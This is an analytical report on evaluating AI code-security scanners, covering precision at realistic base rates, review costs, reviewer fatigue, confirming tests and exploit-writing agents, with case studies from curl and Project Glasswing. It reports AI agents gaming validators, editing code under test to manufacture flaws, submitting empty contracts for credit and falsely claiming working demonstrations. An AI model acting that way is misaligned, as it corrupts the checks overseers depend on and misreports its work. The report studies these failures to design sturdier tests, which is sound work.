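|---|---|
| Unit | one deployed token contract |
| Meaning of "vulnerable" | an outsider could steal a worthwhile sum |
| Raw counts | 100 true positives, 100 false negatives, 10 false positives, 9,990 true negatives |
| Recall, with 95% interval | 50% (43% to 57%) |
| False-positive rate, with 95% interval | 0.1% (0.05% to 0.18%) |

Precision in this test is 91% because the developers included one vulnerable contract for every 50 safe ones. The report should therefore also project precision for the base rates a buyer is likely to face. The next table uses the low, middle and high base-rate estimates for live tokens. The low end of each range combines the worst recall with the worst false-positive rate, and the high end combines the best of both, so the range is somewhat wider than a 95% interval.

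| Base rate | Projected precision | Range | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 2% to 11% | 20 |
| 0.15% | 43% | 26% to 64% | 1.3 |
| 0.6% | 75% | 59% to 88% | 0.3 |

Developers of a tool that ranks its findings should report the counts at several thresholds, including one strict enough for a small team to review the findings. For an agent that writes open-ended reports, developers should replace the true negatives and false-positive rate with the number of lines reviewed and the false alarms per thousand lines. They should also project the agent's precision across a range of flaw densities.

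## Estimate the review work and what it costs

A reviewer has to examine every alarm, including the false ones. The number of alarms per real finding is 1 divided by precision, or 2 at a precision of 50%, 10 at 10% and about 63 at 1.6%. Multiplying that number by the time per alarm and the reviewer's hourly cost gives the review cost per confirmed flaw.

### From alarms to hours

Suppose a firm screens 10,000 contracts, spends 30 minutes on each alarm and pays its reviewer $100 an hour. Scanner A again has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and Scanner B has 50% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

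| Scanner and base rate | Alarms | Real | Hours | Review cost | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1% | 575 | 80 | 288 | $28,750 | $360 |
| A at 0.1% | 508 | 8 | 254 | $25,400 | $3,170 |
| B at 1% | 60 | 50 | 30 | $3,000 | $60 |
| B at 0.1% | 15 | 5 | 7.5 | $750 | $150 |

Scanner A's bill is almost the same at both base rates, but at 0.1% the firm finds a tenth as many flaws, so each one costs about nine times as much.

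The average cost per flaw also understates the cost of finding the last few. At a base rate of 0.1%, A finds three more flaws than B and costs about $24,600 more, or $8,200 per extra flaw. A firm choosing between the scanners should compare the $8,200, not the $3,170 average, with what finding a flaw is worth.

Half an hour per alarm can be far too little. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he says each issue takes hours to days. At eight hours per alarm, A's 508 alarms would take about 4,060 hours, or two years of one person's work.

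Stenberg adds that better reports take longer to assess. If a false alarm takes 30 minutes and a real finding takes four hours, A's review takes 282 hours at a base rate of 0.1%, not much more than before, but 568 hours at 1%, about twice as long, because there are more real findings to assess.

The scan can cost far less than the review. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of an application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The quotation doesn't include the scan's precision, so the cost per real finding is unknown. It would be about $360 if 10% of the findings were real and $3,600 if 1% were.

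### How many false alarms a real finding is worth

Doctors face a similar choice when they decide which patients should have a biopsy. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for such choices called decision curve analysis, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains. It starts with a threshold probability, t, the lowest chance of disease at which further treatment or testing is worthwhile. For a code reviewer, t is the lowest chance of a real flaw at which an alarm is worth examining. The method then calculates a net benefit, where n is the number of units screened:

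net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The last factor converts false alarms into the same units as real findings. At a threshold of 20% it is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, so four false alarms cancel out one real finding. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* derives that threshold from the relative harm of the two errors. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure, the patient should have the procedure only if the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

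A firm can instead calculate t by dividing the cost of a review by the value of a finding. An alarm that is real with probability p is worth reviewing if p times that value exceeds the cost. The value should allow for the chance that nobody would ever have exploited the flaw. A flaw that puts $1 million at risk and has a 1% chance of being exploited is worth about $10,000 to find. If a review costs $50, t is 0.5%, and it is worth reviewing up to 199 false alarms for each real finding.

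The next table gives the net benefit, measured in real findings, per 10,000 contracts at a base rate of 0.1%. Reviewing nothing has a net benefit of zero. The last column generously assumes that a 30-minute review of an unflagged contract would find any flaw in it.

| Value of a finding | Threshold, t | False alarms one finding is worth | Scanner A | Scanner B | Review every contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
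| $50,000 | 0.1% | 999 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| $10,000 | 0.5% | 199 | 5.5 | 4.9 | −40 |
| $5,000 | 1% | 99 | 3.0 | 4.9 | −91 |
| $1,000 | 5% | 19 | −18 | 4.5 | −516 |
| $100 | 50% | 1 | −492 | −5.0 | −9,980 |

Each extra flaw that scanner A finds costs about $8,200, so A is the better choice only if a finding is worth more than that. If a finding is worth less than about $3,170, using A is worse than not screening at all. Scanner B is worth using if a finding is worth more than $150.

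Other measures are not enough to settle this kind of decision. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict prostate cancer. One had the larger area under the ROC curve, 0.67 against 0.61, but its predicted probabilities were less accurate. A doctor could not tell from either fact whether using the model would do more good than harm.

The range of thresholds also has to suit the problem. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which is about screening patients for opioid misuse, plots net benefit for thresholds from 5% to 50%. At a base rate of 0.1%, Scanner A would look harmful across that whole range, although it is useful to a firm that values a finding at $10,000. An auditor should work out the range from the cost of a review and the value of a flaw before comparing tools.

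### Attackers who need $6,000 and defenders who need $60,000

In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) calculate when scanning contracts pays for itself. They built A1, an agent that writes attacks and keeps only those that make a profit in a simulation. They tested it with six language models on 36 past attacks. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of its runs at an average cost of $3.59. The models date from mid-2025, but the economic argument does not depend on them.

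For a defender who monitors contracts continuously, the revised version of January 2026 gives this formula, rewritten here with π as the base rate:

expected profit per contract = π × P × S × R − C

P is the chance that the agent finishes before a real attacker strikes, S is its success rate, R is the revenue from a success (capped at $20,000) and C is the cost of a run, including $3 of overhead. Gervais and Zhou estimated P by repeatedly pairing a random running time with the lifetime of a random past vulnerability, minus a detection delay (the time before the agent starts work). They measured the lifetimes for 19 attacks.

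In the paper's abstract, the chance of success drops from 86–89% with no delay to 6–21% after a week. These ranges aren't comparable, because the first is P alone and the second is P multiplied by S. For o3-pro, the comparable figures are 46.5% with no delay and 21.0% after a week, so a week's delay reduces its chance of success by a little over half.

The main text says that o3-pro stays profitable with a 30-day delay at a base rate of 0.1%, while a figure caption gives 0.6%. The formula rules out 0.1%, because even with a seven-day delay the expected revenue is at most 0.1% × 21% × $20,000, or $4.20 per contract, and a run costs more than $6 with overhead.

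The introduction describes profit as a function of "FPR" (usually short for false-positive rate), but the formula has no term for false alarms. A1 discards failed attacks automatically, so a wrong guess adds only the cost of the run. Gervais and Zhou acknowledge leaving out the cost of human triage (sorting and checking findings).

The figures of $6,000 and $60,000 come from a simpler calculation in which attackers and defenders use the same scanner. Each scan costs $3, one contract in a thousand is exploitable, and each side has an even chance of finding the flaw first. An attacker who wins takes the full value of the exploit, V, while a defender who wins gets a bug bounty of 10% of it:

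attacker's profit per scan = πV/2 − $3

defender's profit per scan = π × 10% × V/2 − $3

The attacker breaks even at $6 / 0.001, or $6,000, and the defender at $60,000, ten times as much. A $100,000 exploit would pay for about 33,000 more scans by an attacker, while the $10,000 bounty would pay for about 3,300 by a defender.

The tenfold gap comes entirely from the 10% bounty, because everything else is the same for both sides. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

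| Assumption | Attacker breaks even at | Defender breaks even at | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $6,000 | $60,000 | 10 |
| Base rate of 0.01% | $60,000 | $600,000 | 10 |
| Scans cost $1.22, as in Anthropic's sweep | $2,440 | $24,400 | 10 |
| Bounty of 50% | $6,000 | $12,000 | 2 |
| Defender owns the money at risk | $6,000 | $6,000 | 1 |
| Defender finds the flaw first 90% of the time | $30,000 | $33,300 | 1.1 |
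| Defender reviews false alarms, 5% of safe contracts at $50 each | $6,000 | about $110,000 | 18 |

Cheaper scans help attackers and defenders equally. The gap between them almost disappears if the defender usually finds the vulnerability first, which a project can arrange by scanning its own code before launch. The project also protects the contract's full value, whereas an outsider earns only a share of it as a bounty. The published result is therefore best read as a warning about relying on outsiders who work for bounties, not as evidence that defence always costs more than attack.

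The calculation also assumes that a scan never misses a flaw. If each side independently finds 54% of flaws, its chance of winning falls from 50% to about 39%, and the break-even values rise to about $7,600 and $76,000, which still differ by a factor of ten.

False alarms widen the gap. At a 5% false-positive rate, reviewing them costs $2.50 per contract, nearly as much as the scan. At Scanner B's 0.1% rate, review would cost $0.05 per contract, and the defender would break even at about $61,000. Attackers can avoid most of the review cost by testing each attack in a simulation, and they don't need to write a convincing report.

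### What rare findings do to reviewers

The arithmetic so far assumes that a reviewer recognises every real flaw, but people often miss things they seldom see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The share of real flaws among the alarms a reviewer checks is the tool's precision, not the base rate of the code. At a base rate of 0.1%, Scanner A's precision is 1.6%, close to the target rate in the experiment's rarest condition. If the reviewer misses 30% of the real flaws, they would confirm an average of 5.6 of the eight A finds, and the cost of each confirmed flaw would rise from $3,170 to about $4,530. A third of B's alarms are real, so its reviewer might miss only about 7% and confirm an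 average of 4.65 of the five flaws B finds. A's lead over B would then fall from three flaws to about one.

Images are quicker to search than code, so the effect on code reviewers could be smaller or larger. Experience does not guarantee protection from it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport security staff were also susceptible.

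The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. A reviewer who often sees missing permission checks could therefore still overlook a rare accounting flaw.

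*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help searchers detect rare targets, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only one increased detection, and it also raised false alarms. In that attempt, searchers saw short bursts of images in which targets were common and were told whether their answers were right.

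Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found far fewer misses when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many of the errors were hasty responses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses in a study of 60 people to lapses of attention. Letting reviewers reopen a rejected alarm should help with hasty errors, and shorter sessions might help with lapses of attention.

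Embrey (1976), in a thesis on industrial inspection, found that people could adjust how readily they called an item defective when the defect rate changed between sessions, if they got feedback. They could also adjust to a change during a session if someone warned them first.

A firm could apply this by mixing alarms about planted flaws into the queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Adding 51 such alarms to A's 508 would raise the share of alarms that point to a flaw from 1.6% to about 11%. Reviewing them would take another 25 hours and cost about $2,500. The firm would also learn how often its reviewers miss a flaw.

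False alarms can also make people stop using a tool. The makers of one commercial code analyser found that problems easily arose once more than about 30% of its reports were false. Programmers ignored the tool, or labelled real but complicated bugs as false alarms, which reduced their trust further. The first few reports mattered most, and the company aimed for fewer than 20% false alarms from its established checks. A tool with 80% recall at a base rate of 0.1% would need a false-positive rate of at most about 0.03% to keep false alarms below 30% of its reports.

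### curl's flood of reports

In early July 2025, Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. About 20% were AI "slop", such as reports of flaws in functions that did not exist. The project was then paying rewards for real findings and had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them since 2019.

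Rejecting a bad report still took skilled work. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) says that assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the security team's seven members. If three people spent two hours each on every report, a precision of 5% would mean 120 hours of work per real vulnerability.

Curl ended its bounty on February 1, 2026. By April, as Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, so maintainers examined six or seven reports for each real one. Precision had tripled, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, so the total work still grew. Ending the bounty may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI models also improved over the same months, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

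In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. All of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI, and most were accurate. The main weakness was in judging whether a bug was a vulnerability and how serious it was, which human reporters also find difficult.

The volume of reports was unmanageable despite their accuracy. Around the same time, about ten new reports arrived each day for most of a week, according to Stenberg (2026), in *\[Daniel's week\] October 24, 2026*. The key maintainers were so overloaded that the project decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public so that others could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, notes that over 90% of reports in the last few years had been below high severity.

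A batch of reports from November shows how much the definition of a false alarm matters. Curl had joined a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The service sent 45 reported vulnerabilities, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
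| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Precision was 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for real problems of any kind. The curl project had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains the 11%. The fix suggested in the completely wrong report would have replaced correct code with code containing the flaw the report described. The ordinary bugs were worth fixing, though few users were likely to run into them. Two weeks later, the maintainers still had to deal with 11 of the reported problems.

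Other AI tools have done better on curl. Engineers at the security company AISLE, working with its AI tools, found 35 vulnerabilities that curl later published. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) praised the findings as detailed and accurate. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), the company's own account, describes one batch in which 29 reports led to six published vulnerabilities, a precision of 21%. Days earlier, tools from OpenAI and Anthropic had listed no findings in the same project. An empty list takes no work to review, but it does not show that the code is safe.

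### High precision and a long queue for fixes

The strongest large-scale evidence of high precision comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in widely used software. In its first update, Anthropic reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source code, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 valid, a precision of 90.6%, and confirmed the high or critical rating for 1,094, or 62.4% of those assessed.

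Smaller tests by vendors suggest the same. *Xint's False Positive Rate* (Leano, 2026) reports that researchers tried to demonstrate the flaws that Xint, an AI scanner, rated most severe. They succeeded for 14 of 17 in OpenSSL, 17 of 21 in Ghostscript and 21 of 27 in Postgres. Each attempt usually took 15 to 20 minutes.

The company's advertised "false positive rate" of under 25% is the share of its most severe alarms that were false. In OpenSSL, Xint flagged 411 possible flaws. At 20 minutes each, testing the top 17 would take about six hours, and testing all 411 would take 137 hours. These results don't show how many of the other 394 were real.

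| Findings checked | What counted as correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 45 from Anthropic's service, in curl | a vulnerability | 11% |
| 45 from Anthropic's service, in curl | any real problem | 91% |
| 29 from AISLE, in curl | a published vulnerability | 21% |
| 1,752 from Mythos Preview, rated high or critical | a valid finding | 91% |
| 1,752 from Mythos Preview, rated high or critical | confirmed as high or critical | 62% |
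| 65 from Xint, among its most severe | a working demonstration | 80% |

These figures show that AI tools can now produce lists in which most findings are real, at least when reviewers start with the findings the tool rates most serious. The figures can't be used to rank the tools, because the code, the severity and the standard of proof all differ.

OpenAI has published figures for its code-security agent, Codex Security, but not its precision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* reports that the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is about one serious finding per 106 commits. Reviewing all 11,353 findings at 30 minutes each would take almost 5,700 hours.

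OpenAI also said that "false positive rates on detections" had fallen by more than half during testing. How much that helps depends on the starting point and how the rate is defined. If it is the share of alarms that are false, a fall from 90% to 45% would raise precision from 10% to 55%. If it is the share of safe commits flagged, halving it would raise precision from 10% to only about 18%.

After the review, someone still has to tell the maintainers about each true finding, write a fix and release it. The security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws five months into Project Glasswing. Only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, and 202 were marked as fixed. In the ledger, Anthropic identified human triage and review as the step that limited the rate of disclosure.

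By November, VulnCheck had counted 217 fixed flaws and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the reported flaws were marked as fixed. Some of the other 96% may be false alarms, but others are real flaws that maintainers haven't had time to deal with, and attackers could find those in the meantime.

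Critics have asked for more evidence on this point. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a June post on security writer Bruce Schneier's website, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Publishing details of unfixed flaws would help outsiders check the precision figures, but would also help attackers.

Better precision does not shorten the queue for fixes. If a scanner yields 20 confirmed flaws a week and developers can fix five, the backlog grows by 15 a week, or 780 a year. Raising precision from 50% to 100% would spare reviewers 20 false alarms a week, but the backlog would grow just as fast unless they could use the time saved to fix flaws. A firm should therefore count unreviewed alarms, rejected alarms and confirmed but unfixed flaws separately. It needs a stricter threshold or more reviewers if unreviewed alarms are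 piling up, and more developers or slower scanning if unfixed flaws are.

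## Add a confirming test before a person reviews the alarm

After a positive HIV screening test, laboratories normally run a different kind of test before making a diagnosis. If the two disagree, they may run a third that looks for the virus's genetic material. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the virus, and the screening test flags everyone who has it and 0.5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it flags 10 who are infected and about 50 who aren't, so 17% of its positives are right. The laboratory then needs to run the second test on only about 60 samples. If that test clears 99% of the false positives and none of the true ones, 95% of the remaining positives are right.

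Repeating the first test would help less, because a substance in the blood that caused one false positive would probably cause another. Similarly, an unusual but harmless function that misleads a model once may well mislead the same model again.

### How two tests combine

At a base rate of 0.1%, Scanner A (80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate) raises 8 real alarms and about 500 false ones per 10,000 contracts, a precision of 1.6%. If a confirming test passes 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 7.2 real alarms and 5 false ones remain, and precision rises to 59%. Overall recall falls to 72% (90% of 80%).

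In terms of odds, the two likelihood ratios multiply:

odds after both tests = π / (1 − π) × s₁ / f₁ × s₂ / f₂

The scanner's ratio is 16 and the confirming test's is 0.90 / 0.01, or 90. Together they multiply the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 1,440. The rates s₂ and f₂ must describe how the confirming test performs on code that the scanner flagged. If the two tests err independently, rates measured on ordinary code are enough. Otherwise, the auditor has to measure s₂ and f₂ on the scanner's alarms.

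If the confirming test let through 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 100 would remain and precision would be 7%. Even a small amount of code that always fools both tests can greatly reduce precision. In the next table, some false alarms come from such code, and the confirming test lets through 1% of the rest.

| Share of false alarms that always fool both tests | False alarms left | Precision |
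|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 59% |
| 1% | 10 | 42% |
| 5% | 30 | 20% |
| 20% | 104 | 6% |

If the scanner and the confirming test make independent errors, a reviewer would have 12 alarms to examine instead of 508. The reviewer could also overlook fewer flaws. If reviewers miss 30% of real flaws when few alarms are real and 7% when about half are, as in the visual search experiment, they would confirm 5.6 of the scanner's 8 flaws without the confirming test and 6.7 with it. The test would miss 0.8 flaws, but the reviewer would catch more than enough additional flaws to make up for this because the work would be less monotonous.

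### Ask another model

The simplest confirming test is to ask a model whether the alarm is right. How much this helps depends on how often the second model repeats the first one's mistakes. If both models wrongly flag a share f of safe code, and r is the correlation between their mistakes, the second model repeats this share of the first one's false alarms:

f + r(1 − f)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the mistakes of nine models that judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. The nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)).

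The correlation may be different when models judge code. But if it were also 0.39 for two models with Scanner A's error rates, the second would repeat 42% of the first's false alarms and 88% of its true alarms. Precision would rise from 1.6% to only 3.2%, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

PentesterLab (2026) reports an effect of similar size. About 80% of the findings from one team's AI system were false. The team told a second agent to disprove them, which reduced the share to about 60%. That multiplies the odds that a finding is real by 2.7, which would raise Scanner A's precision to about 4%.

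Using another company's model may not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about two to seven percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even across companies.

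Taking a vote has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick it.

Letting an agent run code does not make its judgement reliable either. In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 96 real bug reports and 96 false ones from seven large programs, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The agents had to write a working demonstration of each bug or say that they could not. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, claimed success on 92 of the 96 false reports, and Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, did so on 82. Some of the demonstrations imitated the program instead of running it.

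AnyPoC divides the work among several agents. One checks the report's factual claims, another writes and runs the demonstration, and a third runs it again and examines the evidence. AnyPoC rejected 82 of the false reports with Opus 4.5 and 92 with GPT-5.2-Codex. The first agent made most of these rejections, before any demonstration was written.

The test somewhat favoured AnyPoC, because it had already rejected half of the false reports, 48 in all. On the second attempt it accepted three to six of those 48, depending on the model. Its results were similar on false reports from other people's bug trackers, so the selection probably doesn't explain most of its advantage.

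More recent models produce much better findings in the first place. By November 2, 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models in open-source software and judged 94.2% valid, according to Anthropic (2026). This is strong evidence that the findings are good, but it doesn't separately measure how well the models check their own work. The firms had also reviewed only a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious.

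### Planted secrets and other checks without AI

XBOW's solution, as Dolan-Gavitt described it in a 2025 talk, was to make the agent provide evidence that ordinary code could check. The strongest evidence was a planted secret, a long random string stored where no outsider should be able to read it, such as in a protected file, a database or an internal web server. An agent has practically no chance of guessing the string, so one that returns it must have got past the protection.

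XBOW could plant secrets only in systems that it controlled or whose owners cooperated. For other targets, it wrote separate validators for different types of flaw:

- For cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, the validator opened the agent's web address in an automated browser and checked whether an agreed message appeared on the right site.
- For open redirects, which send visitors from a trusted site to an attacker's, it checked that the browser started on the first site and ended on the second.
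- For cache poisoning, which makes a site serve a bad stored copy of a page, it checked whether an error triggered by one request came back in response to a normal one.
- For database injection, it sent two requests that should cause delays of different lengths and timed the replies.

Dolan-Gavitt's team used these methods to search packaged web applications from Docker Hub, a public software library. The team planted secrets in each application and attacked it 100 times for each of up to four groups of flaws. They reported 174 vulnerabilities, 22 of which had entries in the standard public catalogue by the time of the talk. About 650 more issues were waiting to be reported, because finding the maintainers and sending them reports was the hardest step to automate.

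With so many attempts, even a small weakness in a validator would matter. If it wrongly accepted one attempt in 1,000, and the mistakes were independent, making 400 attempts on each safe application would produce at least one false finding in 33% of them. A secret that nobody can guess avoids most of this risk.

The choice of validators also affects what a search finds. Just over half of the 174 vulnerabilities were forms of cross-site scripting, which an automated browser can check easily. Flaws in an application's own rules, such as who may see another customer's order, are much harder to check because a program cannot tell from the page alone whether the visitor had permission. The team could catch some of these flaws by planting secrets by hand in private profiles or administrators' pages, which is how it found a way round the access rules of Redmine, a project-management program. But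 this method works only for flaws that reveal information, not for those that let someone change it.

The slides don't give the number of findings the validators rejected or how many of those were real, so readers can't calculate either of the confirming test's error rates. The title's "zero false positives" is best read as a goal, since Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged that some of the looser validators let more false findings through.

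*Ulysses* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method but puts the agent and the checking program on separate machines. The checker reports whether the agent's evidence matches a planted secret, without revealing the secret. For flaws that let an attacker run commands, it waits for a connection from the target, and the network blocks the agent from making that connection itself. For smart contracts, a profit in the simulation can replace the secret, as in Anthropic's sweep.

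### How agents pass a check without finding a flaw

An agent that tries many ways to satisfy a validator will sometimes find a mistake in the validator instead of the target. Dolan-Gavitt gave three examples, all involving the check for cross-site scripting:

- The validator did not check what kind of address it was opening, so an agent supplied one that contained the script itself. The message appeared without any flaw in the site.
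- The developers had turned off the browser rule that keeps one site from interfering with another, and an agent used this to alter the browser's history and pass the check.
- The validator also accepted text in the browser's log as proof, and an agent got the right text into the log without a genuine flaw.

Mistakes in the test environment can cause the same problem. When the team left an application's default passwords unchanged, many agents "solved" it by logging in as the administrator.

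Agents have also tampered with the code under test. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), from the internet company Cloudflare, describes agents that edited the source code until their attack worked and then reported the flaw they had created. Other agents wrote tests that proved something trivial, for example, that a function for running commands runs commands. Cloudflare now makes each agent state who the attacker is and which protection the attack breaks, and it runs every demonstration on an unmodified copy of the code.

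Partial credit can create another loophole. CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues' benchmark of real smart contract attacks, at first gave agents some credit for an exploit that compiled, and agents earned it by submitting empty contracts. Agents that had to fix a flaw sometimes made the contract refuse every request, which stopped the attack but also locked out legitimate users. The benchmark now gives credit for an exploit only if it extracts money, and for a fix only if past legitimate transactions still work.

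A captured secret can also prove that the target has a flaw without proving that the reported one is real. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in widely used software. Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 cases, but in 69 of them (31%) it did not use the intended flaw. These captures are useful if the aim is to find any flaw, but an auditor verifying a particular alarm also has to check which flaw the attack used. ExploitGym uses a model for that check, which brings back some of the risk of an unreliable second opinion.

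### Real flaws that the confirming test rejects

A failed attack does not show that the code is safe. The agent may have run out of time, or the test environment may lack something the attack needs. *Antiproof* (2026) cites special hardware and logins through another company, which are hard to simulate and can cause both false alarms and missed vulnerabilities.

A stricter validator lets through fewer false findings but rejects more real flaws. For a flaw that exposes files, Dolan-Gavitt described a loose check that requires one well-known file as proof and a strict one that requires a script that can fetch any file on request.

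*V2E* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for smart contracts. V2E uses a model to write an attack, runs it in a simulation, and checks whether it triggers the flaw and makes a profit. If the attack fails, V2E revises it and tries again for up to 30 minutes. Experts had judged 124 of the 264 reported flaws in the test exploitable and the other 140 not exploitable.

| V2E's verdict | Exploitable | Not exploitable |
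|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 102 | 9 |
| Rejected | 7 | 71 |
| Left for a person to check | 15 | 60 |

V2E therefore passed 82% of the real flaws and 6.4% of the false alarms, a likelihood ratio of about 13. The reported precision of 91.9% depends on a test set in which 47% of the flaws were exploitable. On Scanner A's alarms, the same rates would give a precision of 17%.

Running each attack and applying fixed rules to the result made V2E much more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues let a model decide instead whether each attack had triggered the flaw, V2E confirmed only 44 of the real flaws and 91 of the false alarms, so a confirmation made it less likely that the flaw was real.

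V2E did better on alarms from three conventional tools. For example, it confirmed 27 of Slither's 37 real alarms and wrongly confirmed 2 of its 192 false ones. Zhang and colleagues say this reduced Slither's "false positive rate" by 76.9%. They use that term for the share of alarms that are false, which fell by 76.9 percentage points, from 83.8% to 6.9%.

The next table applies the published rates to Scanner A's alarms at a base rate of 0.1%. For AnyPoC and the two plain agents, it counts any claimed demonstration as a pass, even an invalid one.

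| Confirming test | Real ones passed | False ones passed | Likelihood ratio | Final precision | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 98% | 96% | 1.0 | 1.6% | 78% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 91% | 85% | 1.1 | 1.7% | 73% |
| AnyPoC, Opus 4.5 | 71% | 15% | 4.9 | 7% | 57% |
| AnyPoC, GPT-5.2-Codex | 66% | 4% | 16 | 20% | 53% |
| V2E | 82% | 6% | 13 | 17% | 66% |
| V2E, with a model judging the trigger | 35% | 65% | 0.5 | 0.9% | 28% |

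AnyPoC and V2E worked on different kinds of code, so the table doesn't show which is better. In each study, the stricter tests rejected many more false alarms, but in AnyPoC they also rejected more real bugs. AnyPoC passed 56% to 60% of the real bugs from other people's reports, compared with 75% to 81% of those from its developers' own bug finder.

V2E costs about $0.71 per alarm, so checking Scanner A's 508 alarms would cost about $360. A reviewer would then examine the 39 confirmed alarms at $50 each and find 6.6 flaws on average. The total cost, including V2E, would be about $350 per flaw, compared with $3,170 without V2E. V2E would leave another 215 alarms undecided, with an average of one real flaw among them. Reviewing these would cost about $11,000, which is worthwhile only if finding a flaw is worth more than that.

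Among V2E's failures, four of the seven rejected flaws and seven of the 15 undecided ones required calculations that the model could not do. Others involved contracts that check who originally sent a transaction, which V2E's simulation could not imitate properly. Better models should help with the first problem, but the second needs a better simulation.

### How quickly the loss is shrinking

Recent models can demonstrate many more real flaws than older ones, though how many more depends on the software and the standard of proof. In Huang and colleagues' June 2026 test, GPT-5.5 scored highest on both detection (37.5%) and exploitation (43.7%). An agent got credit for detection only if it named both the right type of flaw and the right function. For exploitation, the agents already had that information, and the score was the average share of the real attacker's profit that they reproduced.

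The 43.7% is therefore not the share of flaws that GPT-5.5 could confirm. That share could be higher, because a confirming test might accept any worthwhile profit, and the agent must have made some profit in at least 43.7% of cases to reach that average. With the same agent software, GPT-5.2 scored 17.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 43.3%, so most of the improvement came between those two models. Scores were somewhat lower on attacks that happened after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 38.8% on those and 44.9% on older ones.

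Cheng and colleagues found a larger jump with Mythos Preview, in evaluations that Anthropic published in May 2026. The test used 12 smart contract attacks that became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit the flaw in every case, with up to eight attempts at each. A perfect score on 12 cases is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. The test also included only flaws that human attackers had already exploited.

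Browsers and operating systems were harder to exploit. With a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of ExploitGym's 898 cases, or 17%, compared with 15 cases for Claude Opus 4.6. A confirming test that required a complete attack on such software would still have rejected most of the real flaws.

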